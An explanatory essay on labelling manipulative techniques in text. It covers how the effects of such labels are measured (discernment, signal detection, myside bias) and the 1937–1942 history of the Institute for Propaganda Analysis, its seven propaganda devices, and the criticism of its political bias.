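# What Propaganda-Analysis Education Teaches About AI Tools That Label Manipulation

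## What a manipulation label is and how its effect is measured

A manipulation label is a note on a passage of text that identifies a persuasive method in it, such as an appeal to fear or a false choice between two options. Software can now add these notes while a person reads. Teachers tried something similar by hand from 1937, when the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in New York began training American students to spot seven propaganda devices. Both approaches are meant to help people judge a message better by showing them how it tries to persuade them.

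A technique label, a fact-check and a source label would each address a different aspect of this sentence from an imaginary mayoral race: "Burglary has doubled under this mayor, and if she wins again no family will be safe." A technique label would mark the second half as an "appeal to fear". A fact-checker would compare the first half with police figures and mark it true, false or misleading. A source label would show, without assessing the wording, that the sentence came from the rival candidate's campaign, and might rate how reliable that campaign has been.

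A technique label describes how a passage persuades, while a fact-check label records whether its claim is true. A warning that burglary has doubled still appeals to fear if the figure is correct, and a dull sentence such as "Burglary fell by 3 percent last year" may be false without using any technique. A reader who takes a technique label to mean "false" has therefore misread it.

Each of the older labels has a known weak spot. A bare warning that a post is false does not suit material that misleads without being entirely fake, a problem that *More Than Just Warnings* (2025) takes up in an online experiment with 537 people, where finer-grained indicators led to more nuanced opinions. As for sources, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. They found no statistically significant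 difference in how well people told true news from false between studies that displayed the source and studies that did not. (That compares one study with another, which is weaker than a randomised test, and an outlet's name is less informative than a rating of it.)

### Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and lets them weigh those reasons. Coercion uses threats that no sensible person would defy. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). A workable definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or misleads its target's judgement.

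The definition is hard to apply. If "bypassing" means going completely unnoticed, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, then the definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, which most people would call manipulative. If it means any influence other than argument, the definition becomes too broad, covering graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule that ask people to imagine themselves on the receiving end. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason, as Iago does with Othello. Others hold that pressure short of coercion is enough, since peer pressure and emotional blackmail need not fool anybody.

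The trickery account is probably the most useful one for thinking about labels, because it shows what a label cannot settle. In the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 version, an emotion goes wrong when it does not suit the situation. If burglars are working through the town street by street, fear is fitting and the mayoral sentence is a warning. The same words are closer to a trick if the yearly count went from two burglaries to four, even though "doubled" is accurate. Claudia Mills, another philosopher in this tradition, adds that the speaker must know the reasons on offer are bad, and readers cannot tell that from the sentence alone either.

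Honest speakers often use the same techniques. Doctors frighten smokers, teachers cite authorities, and road-safety campaigns repeat one slogan for years. A technique label can therefore correctly identify an appeal to fear even when the speaker has done nothing wrong. This is different from a false positive, which is a label on a passage that does not use the technique.

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with propaganda. Definitions commonly start from organised persuasion of a large audience in a political cause, and many philosophers add that the persuasion must work in a defective way. Randal Marlin requires that it bypass or suppress people's rational judgement. Sheryl Tuttle Ross requires an "epistemically defective" message, and she counts emotional arousal among the defective means. Hyska (2022), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, argues that such definitions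 miss important cases. Official discourse in Hafiz al-Asad's Syria praised the president as the country's "premier pharmacist", and according to Lisa Wedeen's ethnography nobody believed it. The absurdity of the claim showed that the state could fill the media with whatever it liked, and citizens who concluded that resistance was dangerous were reasoning soundly.

In *Propaganda*, Wimberly reaches a similar view from the papers of propagandists, especially the publicist Edward Bernays. Bernays set out to create groups with their own identity and habits, and treated changing people's beliefs as only one way to do it. If that is right, a tool that checks a text sentence by sentence will miss a good deal of propaganda, however well it recognises techniques. The word "propaganda" can also be misread on a label. Hyska notes that American leftists have long used it for their own material without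 meaning any criticism, while people nearer the political centre use it almost exclusively to condemn.

### What a study can count as success

If a class learns about appeals to fear and then meets the sentence about burglary, the simplest thing to record is whether the students can name the technique. But in a test made up only of fear appeals, a student who answers "fear appeal" every time gets full marks. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) point out this problem in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. In one experiment, viewers watched a short YouTube video explaining a technique such as the false dichotomy, then saw a statement that used it and picked the technique from a list. They did better than people who had not watched, but the test included no statements without manipulation, so it could not show whether the viewers had also begun to see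 manipulation where there was none.

A researcher might instead ask whether the students resist the message, for example by worrying less about burglary or feeling less inclined to vote against the mayor. Whether resistance is a gain depends on the message, because people can also resist a sound warning.

Studies can also measure lasting skill, meaning what people can do weeks later or once the label is gone. A label identifies manipulation for readers, who may learn from it or just rely on it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024), which introduces a toolbox of nine measures against misinformation, makes a related distinction: media literacy tips build people's own competence, while experts or platforms must supply fact-checking labels. Lasting effects are hard to get from either. In *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and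 confidence calibration*, Guigon, Geay and Charpentier accept that teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance reliably improves recognition in the short term, but judge that these gains seldom become lasting resistance. Their paper is a comment piece arguing for a different kind of training, so it is more a reason to look for follow-up tests than a finding.

The two remaining outcomes matter most and are the easiest to confuse. Discernment is how much more a person believes true statements than false ones. General scepticism is believing both less, without getting better at telling them apart.

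### Two trainings that look the same

A hypothetical reader judges 100 true statements and 100 false ones. Before any training, she believes 70 of the true statements and 40 of the false ones. After training A, she believes 70 true and 25 false. After training B, she believes 55 true and 25 false.

Both trainings reduce the number of false statements she believes by 15, so a study that showed her only false statements would score them as equal. Discernment, the number of true statements she believes minus the number of false ones, rises from 30 to 45 under A but stays at 30 under B, because B has taught her to doubt statements in general and she now rejects 15 more true ones too. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends discernment as the main outcome for this reason. It then recommends looking at true and false items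 separately, because the same change in discernment can also come from believing more of everything.

Outside the laboratory, training B leaves a reader less accurate than no training, because true news is far more common than false. If 900 of every 1,000 statements she meets are true, she judges 690 of the 1,000 correctly without training, 705 after training A, and 570 after training B.

Real programmes do produce B's pattern. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (Lyons, King and Kaphingst, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans in which a short health lesson made people more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. People are also less gullible to begin with than worries about propaganda assume. In Pfänder and Altay's pooled data, participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations above false news, and their errors leaned slightly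 towards doubting true news. The choice of test items may partly explain this lean, because the vast majority of the studies used false stories that fact-checkers had already picked out. Three papers that instead drew fresh headlines automatically from news outlets found that participants were worse at telling true news from false and leaned towards believing what they read.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

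Whether a reader believes a statement depends on how well she can tell true from false and on how much convincing she demands. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. The theory grew out of work on radar, where the problem was to pick out a real target in noisy data, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues apply it to headlines in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

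In this vocabulary, which Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, set out plainly, believing a true statement is a hit and believing a false one is a false alarm. (Doubting a true statement is a miss, and doubting a false one a correct rejection.) The theory pictures every statement as having some degree of apparent truth to the reader. True statements form one bell curve along that scale and false statements another, a bit lower down, and the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks:

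d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. One half becomes 0, larger proportions become positive, and smaller ones become negative. For the untrained reader, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is about 0.78. After training A, the false-alarm term falls to z(0.25), or −0.674, and d′ rises to about 1.20. After training B, the false-alarm term is the same as after training A, but the hit term also falls, to z(0.55), or 0.126, so d′ is about 0.80, almost the same as before training.

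Training B shifted the response criterion, the point on the scale of apparent truth above which the reader says "I believe it". Higham and colleagues explain this with an example from Philip Higham's career. He moved from Canada, where an average undergraduate essay got about 70 percent, to Britain, where 70 is a first-class mark, and had to re-mark his first batch with an average of about 62 in mind. His opinion of the essays had not changed, but he had become stricter about what earned a given mark.

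Suspicion works the same way. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* describes earlier experiments in which researchers made participants suspicious of whoever sent them messages. The participants got better at catching false messages and worse at recognising true ones.

The usual measure of the criterion is c, the average of the two z values multiplied by −1. A c of zero is neutral, a negative c means a tendency to believe, and a positive c means a tendency to doubt.

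| | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements believed, of 100 | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| False statements believed, of 100 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Discernment by subtraction | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Criterion, c | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Training A also made the reader somewhat stricter, so a rise in c is not a fault in itself. It is a problem when d′ does not rise too.

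Subtraction and d′ agree in this example, but they don't always. A reader so wary that she believes only 27 true and 8 false statements has a d′ of 0.79, no worse than the untrained reader's, yet subtraction shows her discernment falling from 30 to 19. Rating scales make this problem worse. Higham and colleagues modelled readers who rate statements from 1 to 7, held their ability constant, and changed only how they used the scale. The gap between average ratings for true and false items grew from about 1.0 to 2.2. A study that reports only a wider gap in average ratings has therefore not quite shown that anyone judges better.

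### Help, backfire and partisan use

Another measure is whose statements people doubt. Readers tend to accept claims more readily when they suit their own side, which psychologists call myside bias. In the experiments that varied the political slant of the news, Pfänder and Altay found that people told true news from false about equally well whichever side it favored, but were much more doubtful of news that favored the other side, whether it was true or false.

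Averages can hide scepticism that applies to only one party's statements. Suppose that half of the 200 statements favour the reader's own party and half favour the other party. After a training, she still believes 35 of the 50 true statements and 20 of the 50 false ones that favour her own party. Of those that favour the other party, she now believes only 20 of the 50 true statements and 5 of the 50 false ones. In total she believes 55 true statements and 25 false ones, the same as after training B. But her criterion is −0.14 for her own party's statements and 0.77 for the other party's, so it would be wrong to call the effect "general scepticism".

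In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng call for studies to report sensitivity, overall threshold and myside bias separately. They cite an experiment in which American Democrats and Republicans judged political claims. Participants were good at distinguishing true claims from false ones when asked whether the claims were true. When asked whether they would share the claims, they applied a much higher threshold but distinguished true from false no better than chance. Myside bias was strong in both tasks.

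Those measures correspond to three questions about any attempt to label manipulation, whether in a 1930s classroom or on a phone. The first is whether the labels helped. To show that they did, a study needs to find better discernment, ideally after the labels are removed, and not just correct naming of techniques. The second is whether the labels backfired, by making readers sceptical in general or leading them to see techniques in clean passages. A fair test of this has to include some wrong labels, but most studies do not. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) observe that warnings in experiments usually appear only on real misinformation, whereas working systems also flag accurate content. The third is whether the labels became a partisan instrument. Readers' thresholds answer only part of this question, because the labeller's choices also matter. A labeller who marks every appeal to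 fear by one party and none by its rival can be campaigning even if every label is correct.

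## The seven propaganda devices in American classrooms, 1937–1942

Clyde Miller and Edward Filene founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in 1937. Miller was a former newspaper reporter who taught at Teachers College, Columbia University. Filene owned a department store in Boston and gave money to liberal causes.

Miller traced his interest in propaganda to the First World War. *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (Schiffrin, 2022) retells the story, largely from Miller's own account. In June 1918 he was reporting for the *Cleveland Plain Dealer* when the socialist leader Eugene Debs spoke against the war in Canton, Ohio. Miller took notes in shorthand, told the federal prosecutor that Debs had broken the Espionage Act, and testified at the trial. Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison. Miller went on to France, where he decided that Debs had been right about the war and that he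 himself had fallen for propaganda. He published this account in 1963 without explaining what changed his mind, so it may be tidier than what happened.

Filene came to the subject from business and politics. *Glittering Generalities* (Bauer, 2024) quotes the letters in which he and Miller planned the Institute. Filene first asked whether Miller had studied large organisations such as chambers of commerce "and how they are controlled". Miller replied that he had been developing school courses, and that nobody had yet published anything to help ordinary people spot propaganda. The Institute began with Miller's aim of teaching people to recognise propaganda methods, but within two years it moved towards Filene's question of who was behind the messages.

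They met in March 1937 at a Boston club, where Filene asked for ideas on protecting the public from propaganda. The publicist Edward Bernays also attended. Later that year Filene offered $10,000, a sum the Institute also reported in its first collected volume. Hobbs and McGee's *Teaching about Propaganda* puts his spending on the Institute at more than $1 million, which is hard to reconcile with the $10,000 or with the Institute's later money troubles. Filene died in September 1937, a month before the first bulletin came out.

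Many Americans shared his worry. During the First World War, the government's Committee on Public Information had sent 75,000 volunteer speakers, the "Four-Minute Men", to argue for the war effort in theatres and at public gatherings. By the 1930s many people felt that such campaigns had tricked them, and another European war looked possible. Radio had also given individual speakers enormous audiences. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Detroit whose broadcasts became openly antisemitic, had an estimated 30 million listeners.

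Teachers also seemed keen. In an August 1937 survey of 500 teachers, 98 percent favoured critical study of propaganda in schools. But the professors who ran the survey, from Teachers College and New York University, described such study as preparing young people to be intelligent citizens, a goal few teachers would oppose.

The first-year bulletins of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, collected in one volume (1938), set out three responses to propaganda: suppress it, answer it with counter-propaganda, or analyse it. The Institute chose analysis. It defined propaganda as any opinion expressed or action taken with the deliberate aim of influencing others towards a chosen end, which would include a dentist's leaflet about brushing. The Institute accepted this breadth and said that propaganda could be good or bad, so detecting it did not by itself show a student that anything was wrong.

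### How seven devices became the list

Miller had been working on the devices for at least a year before the Institute existed. *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) traces them to Miller's lectures at Teachers College. A version he wrote for a commission of school administrators, probably finished in autumn 1936, had six devices. It left out "plain folks" and included "flag waving", which later became "transfer". In October 1936 Miller and his assistant Violet Edwards published a list of seven for teachers who wanted to discuss that year's presidential campaign. That list still included "flag waving", and its main example of a testimonial was the straw vote, an informal poll that might draw more voters to the leading candidate. That effect is closer to what the final list calls "band wagon".

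The final version appeared, unsigned, in the Institute's second bulletin in November 1937. According to Sproule, Miller badly needed material for the early issues and adapted what he already had. The changes made the list more general. For example, "flag waving" covered a national symbol or something like it, while "transfer" could also cover a church, a cross or a cartoon of Uncle Sam.

Name calling means giving a person or idea a bad name so that the audience rejects it without examining the evidence. The Institute took its examples from recent politics. Al Smith, a former Democratic candidate for president, said there could be only one capital, "Washington or Moscow", which implied that President Roosevelt was a Communist. When Smith was running, his opponents presented the choice as Washington or Rome because he was a Catholic.

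A more awkward example from the Institute is the argument that Hugo Black "is or was a Klansman" and should therefore leave the Supreme Court. Black had belonged to the Ku Klux Klan in the 1920s, and he admitted it on the radio in October 1937. The Institute objected that critics used the name without presenting the essential evidence and its implications. A student could fairly label the argument "name calling" and still not know that the charge was true.

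In a glittering generality, the speaker attaches an attractive word such as "freedom" or "democracy" to a programme so that people approve it without examining it. The Institute's examples were "the right to work" and "social justice", phrases from opposite sides of the labour disputes of the time.

Propagandists use transfer to borrow the prestige of something the audience already respects. A cartoonist who draws Uncle Sam frowning at a budget for unemployment relief wants readers to feel that the whole country disapproves, and another can draw him smiling at the same budget. In a testimonial, the prestige comes from someone's endorsement. The Institute paired a cigarette advertisement, "When I feel tired, I smoke a Camel", with a statement supporting the union leader John L. Lewis's plan for organising labour.

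The plain folks device presents a powerful person as an ordinary one. Candidates raid the kitchen for apple pie in front of reporters, pitch hay and go fishing. Distillers used the device too, with lines like "It's our family's whiskey, neighbor; and neighbor, it's your price." The band wagon device urges people to join in because everyone else has. The propagandist fills a stadium or stages a parade, often for a group with something in common, such as farmers or Catholics. At election time, the propagandist tells voters that "our candidate" is sure to win, so a vote for anyone else would be wasted.

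Card stacking covers a much wider range of conduct, including lies, omissions, false testimony, misplaced emphasis and changing the subject. The Institute's examples were an ordinary prizefighter promoted as a probable world champion and a war of aggression presented as a crusade for righteousness. The Institute admitted that this device was the hardest to detect, partly because readers often lack the information to expose the lie. Readers can't mark an omitted fact in the text as they can a flag or a famous name.

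The burglary sentence from the imaginary mayoral race fits none of the seven devices well. The list has no entry for appeals to fear, because the Institute thought every device relied on emotion. Sproule calls the framework "an obvious patchwork", held together by Miller's remark that all the devices appeal more to emotion than to reason. That criticism seems fair, since a false statistic read out in a flat voice would count as card stacking even if it stirred nobody.

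Students practised by pasting advertisements and political speeches into workbooks and noting the devices in the margin. They also wrote speeches full of devices for classmates to identify, or delivered one speech twice, first in a monotone and then with as much feeling as they could. At Evander Childs High School in the Bronx, students wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices", in which the devices introduced themselves in a chorus.

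### Icons beside a radio speech

The margin notes developed into something very close to modern on-page labels. In 1939 the sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee applied the seven devices to Coughlin's radio speeches in a book for the Institute, printing a small icon after a phrase to show which device it used. The book sold about 30,000 copies. *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* (Lee and Lee, 1995), a later reprint of their definitions, lists the icons:

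| Icon | Device |
|---|---|
| Thumb turned down | Name calling |
| Glittering gem | Glittering generality |
| Ancient actor's mask | Transfer |
| Seal and ribbons | Testimonial |
| Old shoe | Plain folks |
| Ace of spades | Card stacking |
| Bandmaster's hat and baton | Band wagon |

An invented speech, in the style of the period, shows how the method works:

> I grew up behind a plough, same as you (*old shoe*). The bankers' puppets in Washington (*thumb turned down*) want to kill the River Bill, a bill for liberty and the American home (*gem*). General Hart, who led our boys in France, has read it and backs it (*seal and ribbons*). It will put 4,000 men to work. Every county in this valley is behind it (*hat and baton*).

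Most of these choices are easy, but the general's endorsement is harder to label. It is a testimonial, but the mention of "our boys in France" also borrows the army's prestige, so a second reader might reasonably choose the mask, the symbol for transfer. If every county council in the valley had voted for the bill, the hat and baton, the symbol for band wagon, could mark a true statement.

The sentence about jobs has no icon, and it is the only one that says what the bill would do. Suppose the new reservoir would also flood farms that employ 6,000 people. Then the speaker has stacked the cards by leaving that out, and the ace of spades, the icon for card stacking, belongs after "work". A reader could not tell this from the wording alone.

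In *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, Lee and Lee (1939) told readers to go beyond the icon by separating the device from the idea and then asking, "When stripped of tricks, what is he trying to sell us?" Removing the devices from the invented speech leaves a public works bill with a promised number of jobs and no stated cost, and the reader still has to find out whether the bill is a good one.

They also supplied questions for each device. For a glittering generality, the reader should ask what the attractive word means and whether the proposal is legitimately connected with that meaning. Their example from Coughlin was the "Corporate State", an anti-democratic idea that he presented as democracy. The questions help here because a reader who asks what Coughlin meant by democracy may discover that he meant something else. But she also needs to know what a corporate state is, which she can't learn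 from a gem printed after the word.

The Lees accepted that honest people use the same devices. They wrote that a testimonial can draw attention to a sound idea, and that citizens arguing around a country store's cracker barrel are expected to "stack the cards" for their own proposals. They worried about audiences that heard only one side. Yet they also called the devices "tricks of the trade", and their definition of card stacking covered facts as well as falsehoods and logical as well as illogical statements, so it would include any good lawyer's closing speech.

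The Lees chose their icons by hand for speeches they had studied at length, whereas software now labels text automatically. They also concentrated on one speaker they considered dangerous, so readers had little chance to see how often the same icons would appear in a speech they admired.

### Turning the analysis on the student

The Institute taught a second, much less famous method. Its December 1937 bulletin listed seven numbered "ABC's of Propaganda Analysis", which the Lees later rewrote to begin with the letters A to G. In their version, readers should *ascertain* the conflict behind a piece of propaganda, *behold* their own reaction to it, and *concern* themselves with current disputes. They should *doubt* that their opinions are their own, *evaluate* those opinions, *find* the facts before reaching a conclusion, and *guard* against "omnibus words", which mean different things to different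 people.

Three of the seven steps are about the reader. The Institute argued that people mostly inherit their opinions from family, church, neighbourhood and class, and then trust speakers who resemble them. A student who could find every device in an opponent's speech might miss the same devices in speeches from her own side. This is the myside bias described in the previous section, and learning the seven devices alone does nothing to correct it.

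The step about facts included questions that no study of wording could answer, such as who the propagandist is, what his interests are, and whether they match those of most citizens. The Institute borrowed an exercise on omnibus words from Sam Tucker, a newspaper columnist in Illinois. Tucker took a politician's sentence that began "Liberty and freedom should mean a fair distribution of the rewards of production" and replaced every word he could not define, which produced "Blah and Blah should mean a Blah-blah of the blah of blah."

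The exercise is funny, and Tucker is right to ask whether "fair" means the same thing to an employer and a hired man. But almost any statement of political principle would fail his test. The phrase "the Blessings of Liberty" in the US Constitution would also come out as "blah". The Institute also admitted that it did not know whose speeches Tucker was quoting, although it told readers in the same bulletin to ask who the propagandist was.

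The life-history method took self-examination further. The Institute suggested that after three or four meetings, each member of a study group write an "intellectual autobiography" listing their political, economic, social and religious beliefs, where each belief came from, how long they had held it, and their best reasons for keeping it. Members did not have to show it to anyone, though the Institute thought frank discussion made it more valuable.

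Other exercises drew students' attention to how they argued themselves. Two or three members would sit apart during a discussion and report which devices the others had used. A leader could interrupt a heated argument and call for a minute or two of silence, so that people noticed how they had been talking. The Institute's reason was that students who analysed only other people's propaganda might "feel smug and mentally superior". By 1941 Miller was writing that detecting propaganda and going no further "may be worse than useless".

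Hobbs and McGee see the ABCs as a forerunner of present-day media literacy education and wonder why they faded while the devices lasted. They suggest, while acknowledging that they are guessing, that local leaders may have disliked lessons that treated a pupil's own family as a source of propaganda, or that the programme's opposition to racism made it controversial. It is at least as likely that the devices lasted because teachers could mark a quiz on them in a few minutes, whereas an honest intellectual autobiography has no set answers to mark against.

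### How many students it reached

By October 1938 more than 400 high schools, colleges and universities had taken part in the Institute's experimental study programme. The monthly bulletin had about 4,000 subscribers that year. The Institute corresponded with about 2,500 teachers and estimated that one million schoolchildren were using its methods by the end of the decade.

People usually repeat the last figure, but it is the weakest. If only those 2,500 teachers had used the materials, each would have needed to teach 400 pupils. That is possible over several years in a large high school, but the estimate more likely included many classes the Institute knew little about. A pupil who copied the seven names from a blackboard could count the same as one who spent a term on them. The number of pupils also does not show whether their discernment improved, though a few researchers of the time tried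 to test what such lessons achieved.

One well-documented class shows what a good lesson could look like. Helen Davis taught English at De Witt Clinton High School in New York and used the Institute's study guides. In May 1938 the magazine *Scholastic* printed a student's letter called "In Defense of Hitler". Davis's students checked it for factual errors and prejudiced claims, wrote replies, voted on the best ones and sent them in. The magazine later published its own analysis of the letter. Davis sat on the Institute's study committee, so she was not a neutral witness. Her students also did much more than name devices, so any success may owe as much to the fact-checking and writing as to the list of devices.

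### Too simple, or too cynical

Members of the Institute's board both praised and criticized the list's simplicity. Edgar Dale, an education professor, congratulated Miller on reducing complicated fallacies to terms a fourteen-year-old could understand. Robert Lynd, a sociologist, passed on an undergraduate's remark that the November bulletin read like a high-school freshman's summary of Harold Lasswell, the leading academic writer on propaganda. Lynd doubted that such general material would keep a following. Schools proved him wrong by using the list for decades, but he was largely right about universities. Leonard Doob, a psychologist on the board, later said he would not have dreamed of using the seven devices in scholarly work after the Second World War.

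Sproule reports that members of the board also worried about whether students could use what they had learned on messages they had not met in class, and whether they would become cynical about everything. These concerns are quite close to the lasting skill and general scepticism that researchers now try to measure.

In 1939 Howard Cummings, a teacher, reported that colleagues who had taught propaganda analysis most often objected that students became "cynical and 'smarty'". Another writer asked in 1941 whether the lessons promoted democracy or just a feeling that no newspaper or politician could be trusted. Hobbs and McGee think that calling the devices "tricks" made this worse, since the word suggested that the devices themselves were dishonest.

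Miller replied in 1941 that perhaps two students in fifty went through a temporary spell of "defeatism, fatalism or cynicism". For the great majority, he said, learning to understand propaganda strengthened their belief in democracy. This was a teacher's impression rather than a measurement. It also doesn't quite answer the complaint, because a student can believe firmly in democracy and still dismiss accurate news reports.

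The Institute responded by adding the life-history method and insisting that students judge separately whether a piece of propaganda served a good purpose. Both additions were sensible, but they took more time and skill to teach than the list, so the classes that most needed them might not get them.

In 1942 the sociologist William Garber objected that the Institute had failed to see that "understanding does not necessarily follow the breaking-down of a statement". A student might correctly label every phrase of a fascist speech and still not know why fascism appealed to people in that country at that time. He thought that concentrating on verbal tricks drew attention away from the social setting that let them succeed.

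Garber's criticism of the list is strong, but it applies less well to the Institute as a whole. Besides the seven devices, the Institute's May 1938 bulletin on German fascism discussed unemployment, the neglected middle class and the industrialist Fritz Thyssen's funding of the Nazi party. The criticism applies best to classrooms that used the devices and little else.

### From devices to the people behind a campaign

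The Institute's leaders had begun to tire of the devices long before Garber wrote. In February 1938 a subscriber complained that the bulletin was full of generalities and avoided controversy. He added that the Institute had used "an impressive string of well-known names" to sell subscriptions, in effect accusing it of using the testimonial device. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist and then the Institute's president, forwarded the letter to Miller and said it had enough truth in it to hurt.

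A few weeks later, while reading a draft about business propaganda against Roosevelt's New Deal, Cantril wrote, "We are wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle." He feared that the bulletin would become a thin sheet that well-meaning teachers forced on elementary school pupils. Bauer shows that Cantril wanted more investigation of the motives behind particular campaigns. The historian Charles Beard, another board member, had much the same idea of what propaganda analysis was for. Among other things, he asked "Who is paying for it?" and who expected to gain.

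Miller accepted the criticism. He blamed a shortage of money for the lack of case studies and said some were on the way. He had been planning them since the previous autumn. The first, the May 1938 bulletin on German fascism, still used the seven devices as its framework. By early 1939, when the Institute examined fascist groups in the United States, the device labels had mostly disappeared. Later issues covered chain stores, public relations firms and the propaganda of several foreign governments.

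The issue on the Associated Farmers shows what the new approach could find. The group's name suggested an association of ordinary growers. The journalist I. F. Stone travelled to California to interview people for the Institute and described the group as essentially a front for banks, utility companies, railroads and big growers who wanted to keep cannery workers and fruit pickers out of unions. Someone trained in the seven devices might have suspected "plain folks" from the name alone, but a real farmers' association could have used the same name, and only reporting could show which kind of group this was.

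Investigations of this kind also made the Institute more enemies, who accused it of political bias until it closed in early 1942. The investigations were expensive to produce, and each went out of date along with the campaign it covered. The list of seven devices had neither problem. A class could find a glittering generality in that morning's newspaper, or in a soap advertisement if politics seemed too risky. The Institute's teaching materials kept the list after its bulletin had moved on from it.

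During the war, many teachers replaced propaganda study with exercises in logic, often using invented or non-political examples. The list of seven devices was back in textbooks by the later twentieth century. The textbook publisher Macmillan has put the November 1937 bulletin, *How to Detect Propaganda*, online, including its advice on "bad words" and "good words".

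## How the Institute for Propaganda Analysis was accused of propaganda itself

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis defined propaganda to include propaganda for good causes as well as bad ones, so students needed another way to decide which messages to resist. In its first bulletin, in October 1937, the Institute gave them a test of whether propaganda conformed to "American principles of democracy." Propaganda passed if it tended to preserve and extend democracy, and failed if it undermined democracy.

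The Institute divided democracy into four freedoms. Political freedom meant voting on public issues and discussing them in a free press. Economic freedom meant working, and joining organisations that promote "better working standards and higher living conditions". Social freedom ruled out oppression based on theories of superiority or inferiority. Religious freedom meant freedom of worship and the separation of church and state.

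Most Americans could have accepted some version of that list and still disagreed about what it required. One of the Institute's examples was whether Henry Ford and Tom Girdler, the head of Republic Steel, should recognise the CIO, a new federation of industrial unions. Suppose a steel company buys an advertisement warning that a union contract would make men pay dues to keep their jobs. The company can say it is defending the freedom to work. The union can cite the other half of the same clause, the freedom to organise for better conditions. A student who applied the test honestly could give both sides the same result, whether pass or fail. The clause still leans towards the union, because it mentions a union's purpose but not an employer's freedom to run his own plant.

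Bauer points out that Congress had protected collective bargaining only in 1935, and that campaigners were still fighting for a federal law against lynching. The Institute may well have been right on both subjects, but it presented its view of two unresolved political fights as the settled meaning of democracy. That same month, a *Washington Post* editorial writer called the Institute's democratic principles a worthy objective, but argued that they implied a bias and made the Institute one more propaganda agency.

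The first bulletin also contained a small example of what the Institute warned against, probably card stacking in its own terms. The Institute said that most Americans believed students should analyse propaganda, and cited a 1936 poll by George Gallup. But Gallup had asked whether schools should teach the facts about all forms of government, including Communism, Fascism and Socialism, and 62 percent said they should. The Institute wrote that careful study of propaganda followed "logically" from this result, but it doesn't follow. The Institute did print Gallup's question in full, so an attentive reader could notice the difference.

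### Filene's aims and Beard's objections

Edward Filene, who paid for the Institute's start, had never asked for neutrality. He campaigned for Roosevelt's New Deal and thought that newspaper publishers and bankers were colluding to turn the public against it. In a May 1937 proposal that Bauer quotes, Filene planned to respond with counter-propaganda from his own foundation, the Twentieth Century Fund, and a new educational effort to teach people "how to think" instead of "what to think". A month later he told Miller that the movement interested him "only from the practical side". If it turned out to be mainly "scientific" and did not beat the pressure groups' propaganda, he expected to give it less money.

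Bauer concludes that Filene expected clear thinking to lead people to progressive opinions. The letters fit that reading well, but they are weaker evidence about what the Institute later taught, because Filene died before its first bulletin came out.

Opponents of the New Deal told much the same story but blamed the other side. That autumn the *American Mercury*, a conservative magazine, ran a three-part exposé by its managing editor, Gordon Carroll, on the Roosevelt administration's publicity. He wrote that government agencies were spreading "the doctrine of collectivism", and in the last part he accused Filene of promoting "class-war propaganda".

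Some of the sharpest criticism of Miller's early drafts came from his own board. Charles Beard read some of them in July 1937 and judged them "about on the level of a Communist party tract". He wanted reports "as colorless as a telephone book". In September he reviewed a draft of the first bulletin. Where Miller had concluded that anyone who expresses an opinion is a propagandist, Beard wrote in the margin, "My God—So is science then!" He also objected to sorting propaganda into good and bad. He told Miller, "You are not God," and proposed that the Institute's only test be conformity to democratic principles.

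The test began as an attempt to restrain political bias, though critics took it for a bias itself. The attempt failed, partly because Beard's corrections dealt so much with tone, and a report as neutral in tone as he wanted can still cover only one side's campaigns.

Miller chose his tone tactically. In November 1937 he told Beard that case studies should wait a few months. He hoped that by then careful readers, "especially the more conservative readers", would accept on a rational basis what might otherwise cause "unfavorable emotional reactions". Bauer objects that this leaves conservatives no way to disagree rationally. That is a harsh reading of one letter, but the wording supports it, because Miller does not seem to have considered that someone might examine an analysis calmly and find it wrong.

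### A grocery chain's campaign in plain sight

By December 1938 the case studies were under way, and one dealt with the Great Atlantic and Pacific Tea Company, or A&P, then the largest retailer in the United States. Advocates of small shops wanted special taxes on chain stores. Nineteen states had passed laws against chains by late 1938, and Representative Wright Patman of Texas was pressing for federal taxes meant to drive large chains out of business. A&P had hired Carl Byoir's public relations firm to fight back.

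The Institute told its subscribers that Byoir had helped set up an Emergency Consumers Tax Council in New Jersey, which represented women shoppers in more than 100 communities, and had given it $2,000 of A&P's money. He had also formed a company, Business Organization, Inc., to supply the council with facts and figures and to organise similar groups elsewhere. The Institute presented this as an exposé.

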